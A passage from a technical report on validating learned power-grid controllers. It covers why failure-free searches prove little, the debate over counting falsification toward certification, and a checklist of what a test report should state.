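A clean record, a statistical bound and a proof all depend on the disturbance model or on limits the tester has set. Suppose a tester runs the three-line example 10,000 times without a failure and reports a bound of 3 in 10,000. In the storm version, the true failure probability over ten steps is about 11 in 10,000. More runs with the old disturbance model would move the bound further below that probability.

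Mechanisms missing from the simulator matter more as the controller improves. After the repair that lowers the threshold to 90 megawatts, the controller fails in about 9 of every 100 million steps. Suppose a faulty relay also disconnects a healthy line in 1 of every 1,000 line openings. The last line then carries 180 megawatts even after the controller cuts load, and it trips. This happens in 1 of every million steps, about 11 times as often as the controller's own failure, but a simulator that doesn't model relays would never show it.

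Changes after testing can also invalidate the result, even if the controller stays the same. If demand in the three-line example grows from 240 to 270 megawatts, each line normally carries 90, still within its limit. When one opens, the controller reads about 135 and correctly cuts 60, but this leaves 105 on each remaining line, and both trip. Every line opening now causes a blackout, and the failure probability over ten steps rises about 160-fold to 1 per cent.

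### Whether a clean search should count towards deployment

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give a search that finds no failures when deciding whether to use a controller. Corso and colleagues describe a system as safe if adequate exploration has found no failure, and say that confidence grows with more sampling. Pedrielli and colleagues consider the lack of guarantees for a finite search budget a major limitation that keeps falsification out of certification. Much of the dispute is about what counts as "adequate" exploration, which the coverage measures define only loosely.

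Industry has the same difficulty. Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, worked with 21 practitioners at a car manufacturer on testing automated driving. Five of them rated 12 open questions. The question of how to argue that testing is complete for a driving system built as a single neural network tied for the highest score, 4.4 out of 5. Of the 17 studies the review selected, 16 were about generating critical scenarios and only one addressed completeness. This evidence comes from one company and a small vote, but it suggests research has produced many more ways to find failures than to interpret their absence.

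Supporters of search-based testing can cite ACAS X as a good precedent for using the failures a search finds as evidence, but it offers little support for using a search that finds none. Lee and colleagues say that understanding the remaining collision risk was important for certification, and RTCA, the US standards body for aviation electronics, accepted the system in September 2018. The searches contributed by finding individual failures, while the estimates of how often the system fails came from random encounters.

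Critics can also object that developers choose the search and have a reason to prefer a weak one. Testers can largely address this by using outside evaluators and by planting flaws, which a weak search will miss. It also helps to set the search budget and the definition of failure before the first run.

The objection that a simulator differs from the real grid is harder to answer. In Song and colleagues' vote, the credibility of simulation scored 4.2. One reply is that grid operators already use simulation to check that the grid can withstand the loss of any single line, and that proofs rely on models too. This reply is weaker for a learned controller, which may switch the grid into layouts that operators have never used and for which nobody has compared the simulator with measurements.

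Matching the required evidence to the controller's authority is more workable than accepting only formal proof, as some would. At present, requiring proof would exclude every large neural network, including any that would cause fewer blackouts than current practice. A controller that proposes actions to an operator needs less evidence than one that switches lines unsupervised, provided that the operator has the time and information to reject a bad proposal. For unsupervised control, a search that finds no failures is not enough on its own. Random runs are needed to bound the failure probability, and the search adds evidence about failures too rare for those runs to reveal.

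### What a test report should state

1. **Controller.** Its exact version, any rules around the network such as an activation threshold, and how much of its internal state the tester could read or save.
2. **Simulator.** Its version, solver and time step, and the known failure mechanisms it leaves out.
3. **Disturbances.** The source of the outage and error rates, how the model treats events that happen together, and which disturbances the search could not choose.
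4. **Failure.** The exact definition, the length of each run and the score that guided the search.
5. **Search.** The method, settings, budget and random seeds, with the results of every search, including abandoned ones.
6. **Failures found.** The number of distinct failures after shortening and grouping, how likely each one is, and what a baseline controller and no controller did under the same disturbances. For a real grid, this part goes only to those who need it.
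7. **Empty searches.** The closest approach to failure, how often the same search found a planted flaw, and what random sampling found with the same number of runs.
8. **Random runs.** The number of independent runs and failures, the resulting bound on the failure probability, and every earlier batch that led to retraining.
9. **Weighted estimates.** The proposal distribution, the effective sample size of the failing runs and the largest weight.
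10. **Guarantees and proofs.** The assumptions, the set of starting states, the limits on disturbances and the length of time covered.
11. **Expiry.** The changes to the controller, the grid, demand or the simulator that would require new tests.
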